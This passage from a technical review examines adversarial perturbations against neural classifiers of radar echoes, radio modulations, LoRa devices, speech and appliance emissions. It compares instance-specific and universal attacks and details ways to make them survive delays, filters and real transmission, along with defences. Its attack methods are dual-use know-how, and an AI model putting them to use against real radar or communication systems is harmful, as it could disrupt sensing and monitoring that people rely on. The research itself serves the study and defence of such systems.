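| 0.02 | – | – | 60 | 89 |
| 0.03 | – | – | 70 | 90 |
| 0.04 | – | – | 82 | 90 |
| 0.05 | – | – | 92 | 90 |

The only amplitude with results for all four attacks is 0.01. At that amplitude, the PGD-based universal perturbation caused about 58% as many additional errors as PGD, almost the same share as on the UCR archive. This agreement means little because the share depends on the amplitude. PGD had already reached 98% at 0.007, so raising the amplitude further only increases the universal attack's share.

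Comparing the amplitude each attack needs for similar success is more informative. PGD fooled the network on 50% of the echoes at 0.001, while the PGD-based universal perturbation needed roughly ten times the amplitude, 0.01, to reach 57%. If both perturbations use their amplitude budgets equally fully, the universal one also needs roughly a hundred times the power, or 20 dB more. The FGSM results show the same tenfold difference in amplitude. The instance-specific attack reached 64% at 0.001 and 93% at 0.002, while the universal one reached 69% at 0.01 and 89% at 0.02.

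For the PGD pair, the factor grows at higher success rates. Drawing straight lines between PGD's reported results gives these estimates:

| Success rate | ε for PGD | ε for universal (PGD-based) | Amplitude ratio | Power ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.0012 | 0.01 | 8 | 18 dB |
| 70% | 0.0015 | 0.03 | 19 | 26 dB |
| 82% | 0.0019 | 0.04 | 21 | 27 dB |
| 92% | 0.0037 | 0.05 | 14 | 23 dB |

With 294 test echoes, a success rate near 57% has a sampling error of about 6 points either way, so the ratios are rough.

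They also depend on how well each search worked. FGSM beat PGD at every amplitude up to 0.005, even though PGD can choose any perturbation that FGSM can produce, so PGD was probably under-tuned. PGD cannot use its whole budget if its steps are too small or too few. For example, ten steps of 0.0001 move a measurement by at most 0.001, half of a budget of 0.002. A better PGD would need less amplitude, which would raise the ratio. The PGD-based universal search was also weaker than the FGSM-based one up to 0.04, and improving it would lower the ratio.

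Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, found a gap in the same direction for another kind of radio signal. They attacked networks that identify which of ten LoRa devices, a type of low-power radio transmitter, sent a packet from the distortions that tiny hardware flaws cause in each device's signal. Here PGD beat FGSM, as expected. Against a convolutional network, PGD succeeded on 94.8% of packets at a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 30 dB, while a universal perturbation succeeded on 83.8% at 16 dB. The universal perturbation had 14 dB more power, or five times the amplitude, but succeeded less often. Ma and colleagues added the perturbations in software to spectrograms, which show how a signal's frequencies change over time, so these ratios describe the network's input and not transmitted power.

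Their universal attack levelled off at 90%. They explain that a strong perturbation makes the network attribute every packet to one device, which limits success to 1 − 1/K for K equally common classes, or 90% for ten. The FGSM-based universal attack on radar also stopped at 90%, but if its four classes were equally common, giving every echo the same label would cap success at 75%. The network could still have been giving every echo the same label if that class made up a tenth of the test echoes.

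### What a delay does

Guesmi and Alouani next shifted each perturbation by a random time before adding it to the echo. At ε = 0.002, PGD's success fell from 87% to 1%, which is practically the network's error rate without any attack. At larger amplitudes it lost at least 61 points. The universal attack at 0.05 lost 36 points, leaving it at about 56%. (They write these losses as percentages, apparently meaning percentage points.)

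The radar's high frequency helps explain why the timing has to be so exact. A 3.5 GHz wave completes a cycle in about 2.2 measurements at this sampling rate. If the recording preserves that wave, a delay of one measurement shifts it by almost half a cycle, so its peaks land close to where its troughs should be. Radio waves travel only 4 cm between measurements, so even an attacker with a perfect clock would need to know the distance to the receiver to within a couple of centimetres.

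The linear classifier from the first section shows why bad timing ruins an attack. Its weights are (1, −1, 1, −1), and the perturbation (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25) lowers the score by 1.0. If the perturbation arrives one measurement late and wraps around, it becomes (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25) and raises the score by 1.0, which pushes the input further from the decision boundary it was meant to cross.

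The universal perturbation may have kept more of its success simply because, at 0.05, it had 25 times the amplitude of the PGD perturbation whose success rate fell to 1%. When Guesmi and Alouani added only white Gaussian noise with a magnitude of 0.02, the network mislabelled 17% of the echoes. Without the same noise test at 0.05, it is hard to say how much of the remaining 56% success rate came from the perturbation's shape.

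In a simulated attack on LoRa signals, Ma and colleagues found that aligning the perturbation with most of the signal mattered more than covering all of it. A LoRa packet begins with eight identical chirps, short tones of steadily changing frequency, each lasting about a millisecond at their settings. The attacker listens to two chirps to find the timing, then adds the universal perturbation after a further delay of up to a millisecond, and so misses between 25% and 37% of this opening sequence. The attack still worked better than a universal perturbation that ran the whole time without synchronisation.

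Listening first is much harder with the radar. Its entire recording lasts 86 nanoseconds, which is too short for an attacker to react to the current pulse, so they would have to predict the next one from earlier pulses.

### Training one perturbation for every delay

The other option is to find a perturbation that works whatever the delay. Guesmi and Alouani assume that the attacker broadcasts the perturbation in a continuous loop, as long as one recording. A delay of k measurements then moves the last k values to the front, which is a circular shift. The attacker wants the perturbation δ that does the most damage on average over both echoes and delays:

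maximise  (1/N) · Σᵢ mean over k of L(xᵢ + shift(δ, k))  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Their algorithm approximates this with a version of the summing algorithm. For each training echo that the current δ does not fool, it

1. picks a random delay k and adds the shifted δ to the echo,
2. takes several gradient steps that increase the loss,
3. shifts the resulting perturbation back by k if it fools the network, and
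4. adds it to δ and clips the sum to ±ε.

Over many echoes, components that help only at one delay tend to cancel, and components that help at many delays accumulate.

At an amplitude of 0.05, a perturbation trained this way had a success rate under random delays about 30 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary universal perturbation. That puts it at roughly 86%, only about 6 points below the 92% that the ordinary one achieved with perfect timing.

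This would not work on every classifier. For a linear score with weights w, the average effect over all n circular shifts is

(1/n) · (Σ wⱼ) · (Σ δⱼ)

Averaged over all delays, the perturbation's effect depends only on the sum of its values, because each value lines up with each weight equally often. In the example above, the weights add up to zero, so any perturbation's gains at some delays exactly cancel its losses at others. The same cancellation happens with any linear classifier if the perturbation oscillates evenly around zero.

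The radar network is convolutional, not linear, and repeatedly uses max pooling, which compares neighbouring values and keeps only the larger one. This can make its output sensitive to the strength of an oscillation but less sensitive to exactly where the peaks fall. That is a plausible reason why one signal could work at so many delays, though Guesmi and Alouani did not test it on other architectures. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also proposes perturbations that tolerate a lack of timing, sent against radio signals from a separate, unsynchronised transmitter.

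Averaging over shifts does not always solve the same problem, as a newer radar study illustrates. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, attacked networks that identify which type of jamming a radar is receiving. Their attacker is the jammer, who computes a separate perturbation for each jamming signal and sends the two together. The delay therefore moves both:

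maximise  mean over k of L(shift(x + δ, k))

The perturbation stays aligned with its signal at every k, and only the pair's position in the recording changes. This is a much easier problem for the attack than a perturbation that shifts relative to its signal. When Xing and colleagues delayed simulated signals by up to 30 of their 2,000 measurements, attacks that ignored delays still succeeded at least about 72% of the time, though the test used only signals that had fooled the network before the delay. PGD's success dropped to 1% with the radar echoes, where the perturbation moved and the echo did not.

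Xing and colleagues separately measured the effect of averaging over delays. Adding random time shifts to an ordinary iterative attack lowered its success against the network it was computed on from 93.1% to 86.0%. Its success against other networks rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, probably because the shifts make the perturbation less dependent on details specific to one network. Their complete method also averages over phase changes and noise, and it takes 0.8 seconds per signal. The simulated radar pulse lasts 20 microseconds, so the jammer would have to prepare each perturbation in advance.

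An attacker who controls the transmitter can avoid the timing problem. *The micro-Doppler Attack Against AI-based Human Activity Classification from Wireless Signals* (2025) describes such an attack on systems that recognise human activity from how a body reflects existing radio transmissions. The attacker varies the frequency of the transmitted signal, which smears the pattern the moving body leaves in the reflection. Because the disturbance is part of the signal the body reflects, it does not need to line up with a separate echo.

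### Staying within the echo's frequencies

A defender can filter the input before classifying it. Guesmi and Alouani found the frequency band that contains 95% of the power in clean echoes and removed everything outside it. The filter did not lower the network's accuracy on clean echoes. At 0.05, it lowered the success rate of the ordinary universal perturbation by 34 points and that of the shift-trained one by 20, because both had much of their power outside the band.

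The attacker includes the filter in the search so that the perturbation δ will survive it. After each update, the algorithm converts δ into its frequency components with a Fourier transform, sets those outside the band to zero and converts the rest back into a time series. It then clips the values to ±ε. This adds a frequency limit to the usual projection onto an amplitude budget. The filter then has little left to remove, and a defender who narrows the band to catch the attack would also remove part of the echoes. Some attacks on sound classifiers penalize unwanted frequencies instead of setting a fixed limit.

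Because clipping comes last, the finished perturbation satisfies the amplitude limit exactly but the frequency limit only approximately. Clipping flattens the peaks of a wave, which creates new frequencies, some outside the band. Repeating both steps during the search keeps the out-of-band part small, and in the example that Guesmi and Alouani plot, the filter barely changes the perturbation.

With random delays and the filter in place, the band-limited perturbation succeeded on 84% of the echoes at 0.05, about 2 points less than the shift-trained perturbation without a filter. At 0.02, it succeeded on over 54% with random timing, compared with 60% for the ordinary PGD-based universal perturbation with perfect timing and no filter. White noise of the same magnitude reached 17%, but that comparison overstates the attack's advantage. If the noise was scaled so that its peaks reached 0.02, most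 of its values were much smaller, and it had only about a tenth of the power of a signal that stays near ±0.02.

The frequency limit also makes the radar perturbation somewhat more physically realistic, but the perturbation can still combine the allowed frequencies in ways that no real echo would. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, tested a stricter constraint. They evaluated instance-specific and universal attacks on networks that recognise people or their activities from changes in Wi-Fi signals. When they required perturbations to preserve the correlations that real signals have across time, frequency and antennas, success rates dropped sharply.

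### Shortening the signal to hide it

Concentrating the perturbation in the radar's own band makes it easier to detect in another way, because a defender can check the band for unexpected power while the radar is idle. Guesmi and Alouani therefore tried perturbations that last for only part of the recording.

At ε = 0.03, cutting the length from 600 measurements to 50 reduced the average magnitude of the spectrum by a factor of about four, from 0.26 to 0.07, and its highest peak by a factor of eight, from 3.7 to 0.46. At a fixed amplitude, a signal's total energy is proportional to its length, and the typical magnitude of its spectrum is proportional to the square root of that energy. Making the signal 12 times shorter should therefore reduce the typical magnitude by a factor of about 3.5, which is close to the observed fall in the average.

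Shorter perturbations succeeded less often because fewer measurements carry them. In a linear classifier with weights of similar size, a perturbation one-twelfth as long can move the score only one-twelfth as far. The attacker loses influence faster than the average spectrum shrinks. Repeating the short signal without pause restores some of that influence but also returns the energy to the band.

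### Why adversarial training at 0.002 protects little

Adversarial training is a common defence that trains the network on attacked inputs as well as clean ones. At each training step, the defender runs an attack within an amplitude limit and adjusts the weights so that the network still gives the correct label. Guesmi and Alouani used 20-step PGD with a limit of 0.002. After 500 passes through the training data, the network still labelled 99% of clean echoes correctly.

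The defence reduced the success of weak universal perturbations but did little against strong ones. It was also less effective against a perturbation that the attacker broadcast continuously than against a single short one.

The budget of 0.002 suits an instance-specific attack, because PGD already fooled the undefended network on 87% of echoes at that amplitude. Universal perturbations in the same study had amplitudes of up to 0.05, 25 times larger. Training within ±0.002 does not optimize the network's accuracy so far outside that range.

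The effect of this mismatch can be calculated for a linear classifier. Suppose training succeeds completely, so that no perturbation within ±0.002 can change the label of a given input. The input's score must then be at least 0.002 · Σ|wⱼ| from the decision boundary. A universal perturbation at 0.05 could move the score by up to 0.05 · Σ|wⱼ| if it matched the signs of the weights perfectly. If the score is just beyond the minimum distance, about 4% of that maximum effect is enough to change the label, so a perturbation that matches the weights poorly can still succeed because of its larger amplitude.

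Training at 0.05 would in theory close this gap, but Guesmi and Alouani warn that large training budgets can reduce accuracy on clean inputs. PGD is also a far stronger attack than any universal perturbation of the same size, so the network would have to resist much more than this threat requires. A defender could instead train against universal perturbations at 0.05, but Guesmi and Alouani did not try this. Their results show only that a defence tuned to small, input-specific perturbations does not protect against large universal ones.

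### From recorded echoes to transmitted signals

Every success rate that Guesmi and Alouani report comes from a digital test on recorded echoes. In their threat model, the attacker has a programmable radio and a directional antenna, but they describe no experiment in which they transmitted the perturbation to the radar. They write that the attack worked at different distances when they increased its strength to compensate for signal loss, and that it failed without a direct line of sight, but they give no measurements for either claim.

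The extra amplitude may be easier to deliver by radio than it appears from the tables. The radar's pulse travels to the obstacle and back, so for a small target the echo's power falls with the fourth power of distance. The attacker's signal travels only one way, so its power falls with the square. An attacker near the radar could therefore overpower a faint echo with modest equipment. Reproducing the computed shape is harder. The transmitter would need about a gigahertz of bandwidth, and reflections from the ground and nearby walls would add delayed copies. Training over random shifts prepares a perturbation for one unknown delay, but not for several overlapping copies.

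The closest radar experiment from 2026, in *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, is partly physical. In its testbed, one radar scans an object while another acts as the attacker's transmitter, but the attacks are simulated on the measured data. They target software that reconstructs an image of the object, not a classifier.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, did transmit universal perturbations, using a programmable radio with one antenna and no coordination with the target. They chose signals that stayed effective under arbitrary phase offsets, for much the same reason that the radar attack trains over random delays. Against a network that locates a device indoors, the perturbations increased the median error by an average of 71 cm, from 1.04 m, while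 Gaussian noise increased it by 2 cm. Against a second network, which predicts how a radio channel will distort a signal, they reduced median prediction quality by 4.1 dB, compared with 2.1 dB for noise. Both networks output numbers instead of class labels, so these results cannot be converted into success rates. They do show that a universal perturbation can still degrade a network's output more than noise does after a real transmission, although the difference for the second network was only 2 dB.

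## Radio modulation recognition: transmit power and a real channel

A radio transmitter sends bits by varying a carrier wave, using a scheme called its modulation. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) switches the wave between two phases, quadrature phase-shift keying (QPSK) switches it between four, and quadrature amplitude modulation (QAM) varies both phase and amplitude. A modulation classifier identifies the scheme from a short stretch of received signal. Spectrum monitors and interception systems use such classifiers to identify transmissions, and some jammers use them to detect a particular modulation before they act.

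The receiver removes the carrier and then records two numbers at each moment, the in-phase and quadrature components. Together they give the wave's amplitude and its phase relative to a reference. Many of the experiments use RML2016.10a, a public collection of 220,000 simulated signals in 11 modulations, with signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 18 dB. Each signal covers 128 moments, so the classifier receives 256 numbers.

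Nobody looks at these signals, so visibility does not limit the attacker, but power does. A transmitter has only so much of it, and a strong extra signal is easy to detect. Researchers therefore usually limit the ℓ2 norm, whose square is the perturbation's energy. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, also compare the perturbation with the noise that the receiver has to cope with anyway. They call a perturbation nearly imperceptible if it has no more power than the noise. In decibels,

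perturbation-to-noise ratio = signal-to-noise ratio − signal-to-perturbation ratio

so if the signal is 10 dB above the noise, a perturbation 10 dB below the signal is exactly as strong as the noise.

### Halving the accuracy with a tenth of the signal's power

The instance-specific attack of Sadeghi and Larsson computes, for each wrong class, the gradient that leads towards that class, then uses bisection to find the shortest step in that direction that changes the label. It keeps the smallest of these perturbations. The attack uses gradients only at the original signal, so PGD could probably find a smaller perturbation. Even so, a perturbation about as strong as the noise made a small convolutional network misclassify every signal at all three noise levels they plotted.

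Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation halved the network's accuracy with a tenth of the signal's power, a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 10 dB. Gaussian noise of the same power did far less damage. If the signals in this test had a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, as they did when Sadeghi and Larsson measured run times, the universal perturbation had the same power as the noise. It then also had about the same power as the instance-specific attack, which left no signal correctly labelled.

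They computed the universal perturbation with a principal-component method. The attacker takes N sample signals, computes the gradient of the loss for each and scales it to length 1, which gives the directions n₁, …, n_N. The first principal component is the unit vector v that maximises

Σᵢ (nᵢ · v)²

The attacker then scales v up to the power budget. A direction scores well if many of the gradients point nearly along it or nearly opposite to it, because squaring removes the sign.

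The squares help when gradients cancel, as they do in the four-measurement linear classifier from the first section. There the principal component is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) or its negative, and any multiple longer than 0.4 flips ten of the twenty labels. But the method does not distinguish between v and −v, which flip different series. An attacker should try both on the sample signals and keep the better one, but the published algorithm does not include this check.

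With 50 sample signals, the method took 0.3 seconds on a graphics card. The summing algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took 20.5 seconds at a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 10 dB and 30.5 seconds at 20 dB, and its perturbations fooled the network less often. The principal component requires only one gradient per signal, and the attacker can reuse its direction at any power. The speed is a small advantage in practice, because an attacker computes a universal perturbation in advance and can usually wait half a minute. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) still includes the method, along with PGD, among the attacks on modulation classifiers.

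### One signal per modulation, and a result that breaks the proven order

In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks*, Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) compared PGD with a universal attack and a class-specific universal attack, which uses one fixed signal for each modulation. They built the fixed signals with a version of the summing algorithm that takes PGD steps. Their classifier, a residual network for 24 modulations with inputs of 1,024 time steps, labelled 82.5% of signals correctly when the noise was low.

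PGD lowered accuracy the most overall, followed by the class-specific attack and then the universal one, but at low ε the class-specific attack lowered it more than PGD did. White noise of the same size and a universal perturbation with its values shuffled both had little effect, so the damage came from the perturbation's shape.

The inequality from the first section implies that an ideal PGD attack would do at least as well as the other attack in this comparison. So either the PGD search must have missed better perturbations, or the two attacks had slightly different objectives.

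Sandler and colleagues ran PGD for 50 steps of ℓ2 length 0.05, which can move a signal at most 2.5 from its starting point. These short steps could be one explanation for any advantage the class-specific attack has at budgets above 2.5, but not at smaller budgets, where 50 steps were enough to reach the edge of the budget.

The labels are another possible explanation. The network misclassified about one signal in six before any attack, and PGD might have corrected some of these errors if it ran without true labels. The class-specific attack uses the true modulation. At low ε, where attacks change few labels, a few such corrections could reverse the order. This is a guess about the set-up, and running PGD with true labels would settle it.

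Because of the step limit, the comparison probably also understates PGD's lead at large budgets. The universal perturbation that Sandler and colleagues plot has ε = 8. If PGD started from the original signal, the limit kept it to less than a third of that amplitude, or about a tenth of the power.

Choosing a perturbation by class takes almost no extra effort during an attack, because radios change modulation fairly rarely, and when they do, the attacker only has to load a different stored signal. Later work, such as *Channel-Robust Class-Universal Spectrum-Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks on Modulated Classification Models* (2024), develops the idea for perturbations that must still work after passing through the radio channel.

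### Noise after the attack, and attacks with a chosen label

An attacker cannot predict the noise that a signal picks up between the transmitter and the classifier. Sandler and colleagues simulated this by adding Gaussian noise after the perturbation. As the noise grew, the universal and class-specific attacks eventually reduced accuracy no more than noise alone did. PGD still worked when the noise was as strong as the perturbation.

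A linear classifier suggests why. Each signal has 2,048 numbers, so random noise typically has only 1/√2048, or about 1/45, of its length along any one direction. Noise therefore hardly offsets an equally strong perturbation that points along the classifier's weights, as PGD's would. A universal perturbation has to suit many signals at once, so it moves each score less. It probably leaves many signals only just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can bring them back.

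Fixed perturbations also did poorly when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. Sandler and colleagues tried each of the 24 modulations as the target and measured how often signals from each other class were classified as that target. Universal perturbations, and class-specific ones made for each true class, pushed signals towards the same few labels whatever the target was, mostly one kind of amplitude modulation and to a lesser extent 128-QAM. PGD was far more successful, though some targets, such as 16-level phase-shift keying, were much easier to reach than others. An attacker who only wants the classifier to be wrong can use a fixed perturbation, but one who wants QPSK classified as 16-QAM will usually need PGD, for which Sandler and colleagues found no fast substitute.

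### Who can know the signal in advance

A third party that transmits its own perturbation cannot use PGD, because PGD needs the complete input, and by the time the attacker has received it, that signal has already reached the target's antenna. The attacker can instead store a universal perturbation, or recognise the modulation from earlier symbols and pick the perturbation made for that class.

By contrast, a sender that perturbs its own signal knows every symbol before transmission. It may do this to hide its modulation from an eavesdropper or a jammer. In *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019) simulated a sender that runs PGD on its own clean signal and transmits the result. The sender cannot know the noise at the eavesdropper's receiver.

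The sender's budget depends on its own receiver, which has to decode the message without knowing about the perturbation. Hameed and colleagues allowed the perturbation about 7% of the signal's energy, a signal-to-perturbation ratio of about 11.5 dB. With a signal 20 dB above the noise, the eavesdropper's accuracy fell as follows:

| Modulation | Correct without attack (%) | Correct with attack (%) |
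|---|---|---|
| 8-level phase-shift keying | 98.6 | 1.7 |
| Gaussian frequency-shift keying | 100 | 2 |
| QPSK | 99.6 | 7 |
| 4-level pulse-amplitude modulation | 100 | 9.6 |
| 16-QAM | 48 | 37.6 |
| 64-QAM | 52.6 | 37.6 |
| BPSK | 100 | 76 |
| Continuous-phase frequency-shift keying | 100 | 96.3 |
| Mean (arithmetic) | 87.4 | 33.5 |

The effect on the legitimate receiver also varied with the type of modulation. In a related test, QPSK and both kinds of frequency-shift keying had no bit errors even with perturbations four times as powerful, while 64-QAM, whose 64 symbols lie close together, had many. A sender can therefore disguise QPSK with little harm to reception, but disguising 64-QAM causes many errors for a small gain, since the eavesdropper recognised only about half of those signals even without a perturbation.

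The simulation also supports the finding that PGD withstands noise. The sender's perturbations began to work at a signal-to-noise ratio of about −5 dB, where the noise was roughly 45 times as powerful as the perturbation.

Speed remains a problem for the sender. At 10 million samples per second, an input of 1,024 samples lasts 102 microseconds. To run 50-step PGD on a continuous stream, the sender would have to finish 50 passes of backpropagation in that time or run many copies in parallel. Sandler and colleagues consider this impractical for radio and prefer fixed perturbations, which the transmitter only has to add to the signal.

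The radio channel also affects the two attackers differently. A sender's signal and perturbation travel together, so fading weakens both equally and shifts their phase by the same angle, whereas a third party's perturbation takes its own path to the receiver. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) simulated such a path in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* and found that, at low power, perturbations designed without accounting for it had little effect.

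Their remedy requires the attacker to know the channel. Suppose the channel multiplies the perturbation at moment j by a complex number hⱼ, which changes its strength and phase, and the attacker wants the value gⱼ to arrive. The attacker transmits hⱼ* · gⱼ, where hⱼ* is the complex conjugate of hⱼ, and the receiver gets |hⱼ|² · gⱼ. This corrects the phase and puts most of the power into moments when the channel is strong. Dividing by hⱼ would preserve the intended shape exactly, but it puts more power into moments when the channel is weak, and it worked less well in the simulation. A perturbation tuned to one receiver's channel also failed at another receiver. For an attacker who knows only how such channels usually behave, Kim and colleagues apply the principal-component method to perturbations computed for many random channels.

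### Over the air, from 4 to 16 feet

Sandler and colleagues then transmitted perturbed signals between two software-defined radios at 5 GHz. They placed the radios 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 metres) apart with a clear line of sight, and ran one more test at 16 feet without a clear line of sight. The transmitted signals had very little noise of their own, with signal-to-noise ratios above 25 dB.

The perturbation remained effective over a real channel. Moving from simulation to real transmission over 4 feet lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.4% on clean signals and by 3.7% on perturbed ones. Sandler and colleagues attribute these drops to training the classifier only on simulated signals. At longer distances, accuracy on both clean and perturbed signals changed by less than 1%, although the received signal weakened by 11.8 dB.

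The distance test was fairly mild, however. Signal and perturbation left the same antenna, so the ratio between them stayed constant at every distance. The loss of 11.8 dB is almost exactly the 12 dB expected in open space when distance increases fourfold, so reflections probably had little effect on the received power. Since accuracy barely changed, the receiver's noise must have stayed well below the perturbation. The simulated noise that erased the effect of universal perturbations was much stronger.

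To measure the effect on decoding, Sandler and colleagues generated signals with known bits and transmitted them with a perturbation 14 dB below the signal. The bit error rate was less than 1% higher than with white noise of the same power. This difference leaves out most of the bit errors the perturbation causes, because the white noise causes errors too. Higher-order modulations had more errors, as they do without an attack.

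In their third radio experiment, one radio broadcast the perturbation while a second sent and received the signals on separate antennas, with random delays between the two transmissions. The attack was only moderately less effective than when one device sent both the signal and the perturbation.

None of these experiments appears to have used PGD. Sandler and colleagues say that the separate transmitter broadcast universal perturbations. They do not name the attack used in the distance and decoding tests, but they suggest that the "repeating" perturbation caused some decoding errors, and only a fixed signal repeats. They also write that adding random phase changes while computing the universal perturbation was crucial for real transmission. These tests therefore almost certainly used universal or class-specific perturbations, though it is unclear which. The comparison between PGD and fixed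 signals comes only from simulation, as does the evidence on senders that use PGD to perturb their own signals.

### Why delays do less harm here than in the radar study

Sadeghi and Larsson computed a universal perturbation on one network and used it to attack another. It was nearly as damaging after random circular shifts as before them. In the radar study, by contrast, random delays cut the success of an ordinary universal perturbation from 92% to about 56%.

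The data may explain much of the difference. Let S be a shift by some number of moments and S⁻¹ the shift back. If the classifier f gives every input the same label after a shift, then

f(x + Sv) = f(S(S⁻¹x + v)) = f(S⁻¹x + v)

Adding the delayed perturbation to x has the same result as adding the original perturbation to S⁻¹x, a shifted copy of x. If shifted copies are just as common as the originals, the universal perturbation v succeeds equally often with any delay. This reasoning does not apply to an instance-specific perturbation, because the attacker computed it for x and it now acts on S⁻¹x.

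Modulated signals come close to meeting both conditions. Each input is a short piece of a continuous stream of random symbols, which looks much the same wherever the piece begins, and its modulation does not depend on the starting point. A radar echo, by contrast, is a single pulse whose position in the recording depends on the distance to the obstacle, and the radar network may have learned to rely on that position. This is an inference, since nobody has tested it on both kinds of data. A first test could shift clean inputs and measure how often each network's label changes.

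The carrier probably also affects how much a delay disrupts the perturbation. The radar records its wave directly, so a delay of one sample nearly reverses the perturbation. A modulation receiver first removes the carrier, leaving a signal that changes more slowly, with four samples per symbol in the signals that Sandler and colleagues generated. A delay of one sample therefore disrupts the perturbation less.

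Delays still matter after the carrier is removed, because a delay of a fraction of a carrier cycle changes the perturbation's phase. At 5 GHz, moving the transmitter 3 cm farther away turns the phase by half a cycle and reverses the sign of every value. Sadeghi and Larsson shifted the perturbation in time without changing its phase in this way. Sandler and colleagues addressed this problem by using random phases in their search, and they had also trained their classifier on signals with random phases. The argument about shifts then also applies to phase, with a rotation in place of S.

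Frequency errors remain untested, because a cable synchronised the two devices' clocks in the radio experiments and so matched their carrier frequencies. An independent attacker would have no such cable, and two clocks that differ by one part in a million produce carriers 5 kHz apart at 5 GHz. Over an input of 102 microseconds, the perturbation would drift by half a cycle relative to the signal. A search over constant phases does not account for this drift.

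### Subtracting the perturbation

A receiver can estimate a universal perturbation and subtract it, because the perturbation never changes. Radios regularly send pilot signals, whose content the receiver knows beforehand. Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, estimated the perturbation by subtracting the known pilot from the received signal and averaging the remainder over 10,000 pilots to remove the noise. After the receiver subtracted this estimate from later signals, a universal attack lowered the modulation classifier's accuracy only from 69% to 67%.

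This method works only if the perturbation arrives with the same timing and phase each time, or if the receiver can align the copies. With random phases, the average would shrink towards zero. The method also does not help an eavesdropper against a sender that hides its modulation, since the eavesdropper may not know the pilots.

To make the perturbation harder to remove, Bahramali and colleagues replaced it with a neural network G that turns a random number z into a new perturbation each time. They train G to maximise

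mean over i and z of L(xᵢ + G(z))

within a power limit. Every perturbation is still independent of the input. In an early version the outputs were so similar that subtracting their average weakened the attack. Bahramali and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards distance between successive outputs, and averaging no longer helped the receiver. They also rotated each perturbation by a random phase during training.

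When the receiver used the subtraction defence, this attack lowered accuracy from 69% to 23%. The receiver did not have the attacker's generator, so it trained its own and subtracted that network's output. Subtracting the wrong perturbation amounts to adding another one, and Bahramali and colleagues found that this made the attack more effective, so a receiver would do better without this defence. The drop to 23% therefore overstates the generator's strength. Without any defence, the generator was not significantly better than a single universal perturbation. All of these results come from simulations.

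Detecting a single attacked signal is harder than estimating a perturbation from thousands. In *Radio Signal Classification by Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning* (Wu, Adermann and colleagues, 2023), a statistical test compared the values in each attacked signal with those in clean signals. For attacks on a convolutional network that classified three modulations, the test flagged 28.1% of PGD signals at a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 15 dB. It flagged 10.6% of signals with a universal perturbation at 12 dB, although this perturbation had twice the power. The test ignores the order of the values, so it can miss a perturbation that changes their pattern in time.

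### Rejecting suspicious signals

Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) add a rejection option to the classifier in *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*. They pass the output of the network's last feature layer to a support vector machine, which scores each modulation by how close these features are to those of training examples. If no score reaches a threshold, the system rejects the signal as an attack. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024) also uses neural rejection.

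Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 5,490 signals from RML2016.10a, all 10 dB above the noise. They computed each universal perturbation from 50 training signals and repeated the experiment ten times. The white-box attack took the support vector machine and the threshold into account. When the perturbation was as strong as the noise, the system's accuracy was almost 20% higher than the undefended network's.

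Zhang and colleagues set the defence's threshold so that the system rejects 10% of the clean signals it would otherwise label correctly. The gain in accuracy under attack may also be smaller than it appears. Their attack algorithm counts a rejected signal as a failed attack. If the reported accuracy likewise counts rejected signals as correct, part of the gain comes from signals whose modulation the receiver still has not identified. They tested only universal perturbations, so their results do not show whether the system would stop a sender that runs PGD on its own signal.

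## Speech commands and appliance emissions: looped playback and filtering

A loudspeaker can loop a perturbation in a room so that some part of it is playing whenever someone starts to speak. The attacker then doesn't need to know what the person will say or when. Coda and colleagues designed a universal perturbation for this use and tested it in software on two sets of recordings.

The first set, Speech Commands, consists of one-second clips of ten spoken words such as "stop" and "go", with 16,000 measurements each. The second, Corona Duff, contains voltage recordings from 20 household devices, including a table fan and an alarm clock. Electrical devices unintentionally emit signals that differ between devices, so a classifier can use them to tell which device is running. Each input covers a tenth of a second and has 19,200 measurements.

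Both classifiers are residual networks that Coda and colleagues took from image recognition and retrained. The software first converts each recording into a spectrogram and passes its real and imaginary parts to the network as two channels, so the network receives both the strength and phase of each frequency. The attacker can compute gradients through this conversion to adjust the original waveform.

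### Shifting the loop by turning phases

As in the radar attack, the search shifts the perturbation by a random time at every training step. Coda and colleagues do this in the frequency domain. A Fourier transform writes the loop as a sum of waves, where wave k completes k cycles per loop and a complex number V[k] gives its strength and phase. To start the loop t measurements later in its cycle, out of T in total, the algorithm computes

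V′[k] = V[k] · e^(2πi·k·t/T)

Shifting a loop of T measurements by t measurements changes the phase of wave k, which completes k cycles per loop, by k·t/T of a cycle. In a one-second speech loop of 16,000 measurements, a shift of 8 measurements changes the phase of the 500 Hz wave by a quarter of a cycle and that of the 1,000 Hz wave by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. Each wave keeps its strength, so a shift does not move the perturbation's power to other frequencies.

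### Keeping the perturbation close to the data's spectrum

The radar attack deleted every component outside a fixed band. Coda and colleagues instead add a penalty to the loss, which also constrains how much power the perturbation has at each frequency within the band. The search minimises

−(classification loss) + β · (spectral penalty)

where β sets how much the attacker cares about the spectrum. (The published pseudocode adds the gradient of this quantity where it should subtract it.)

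For the first 80% of training, the penalty at each frequency is

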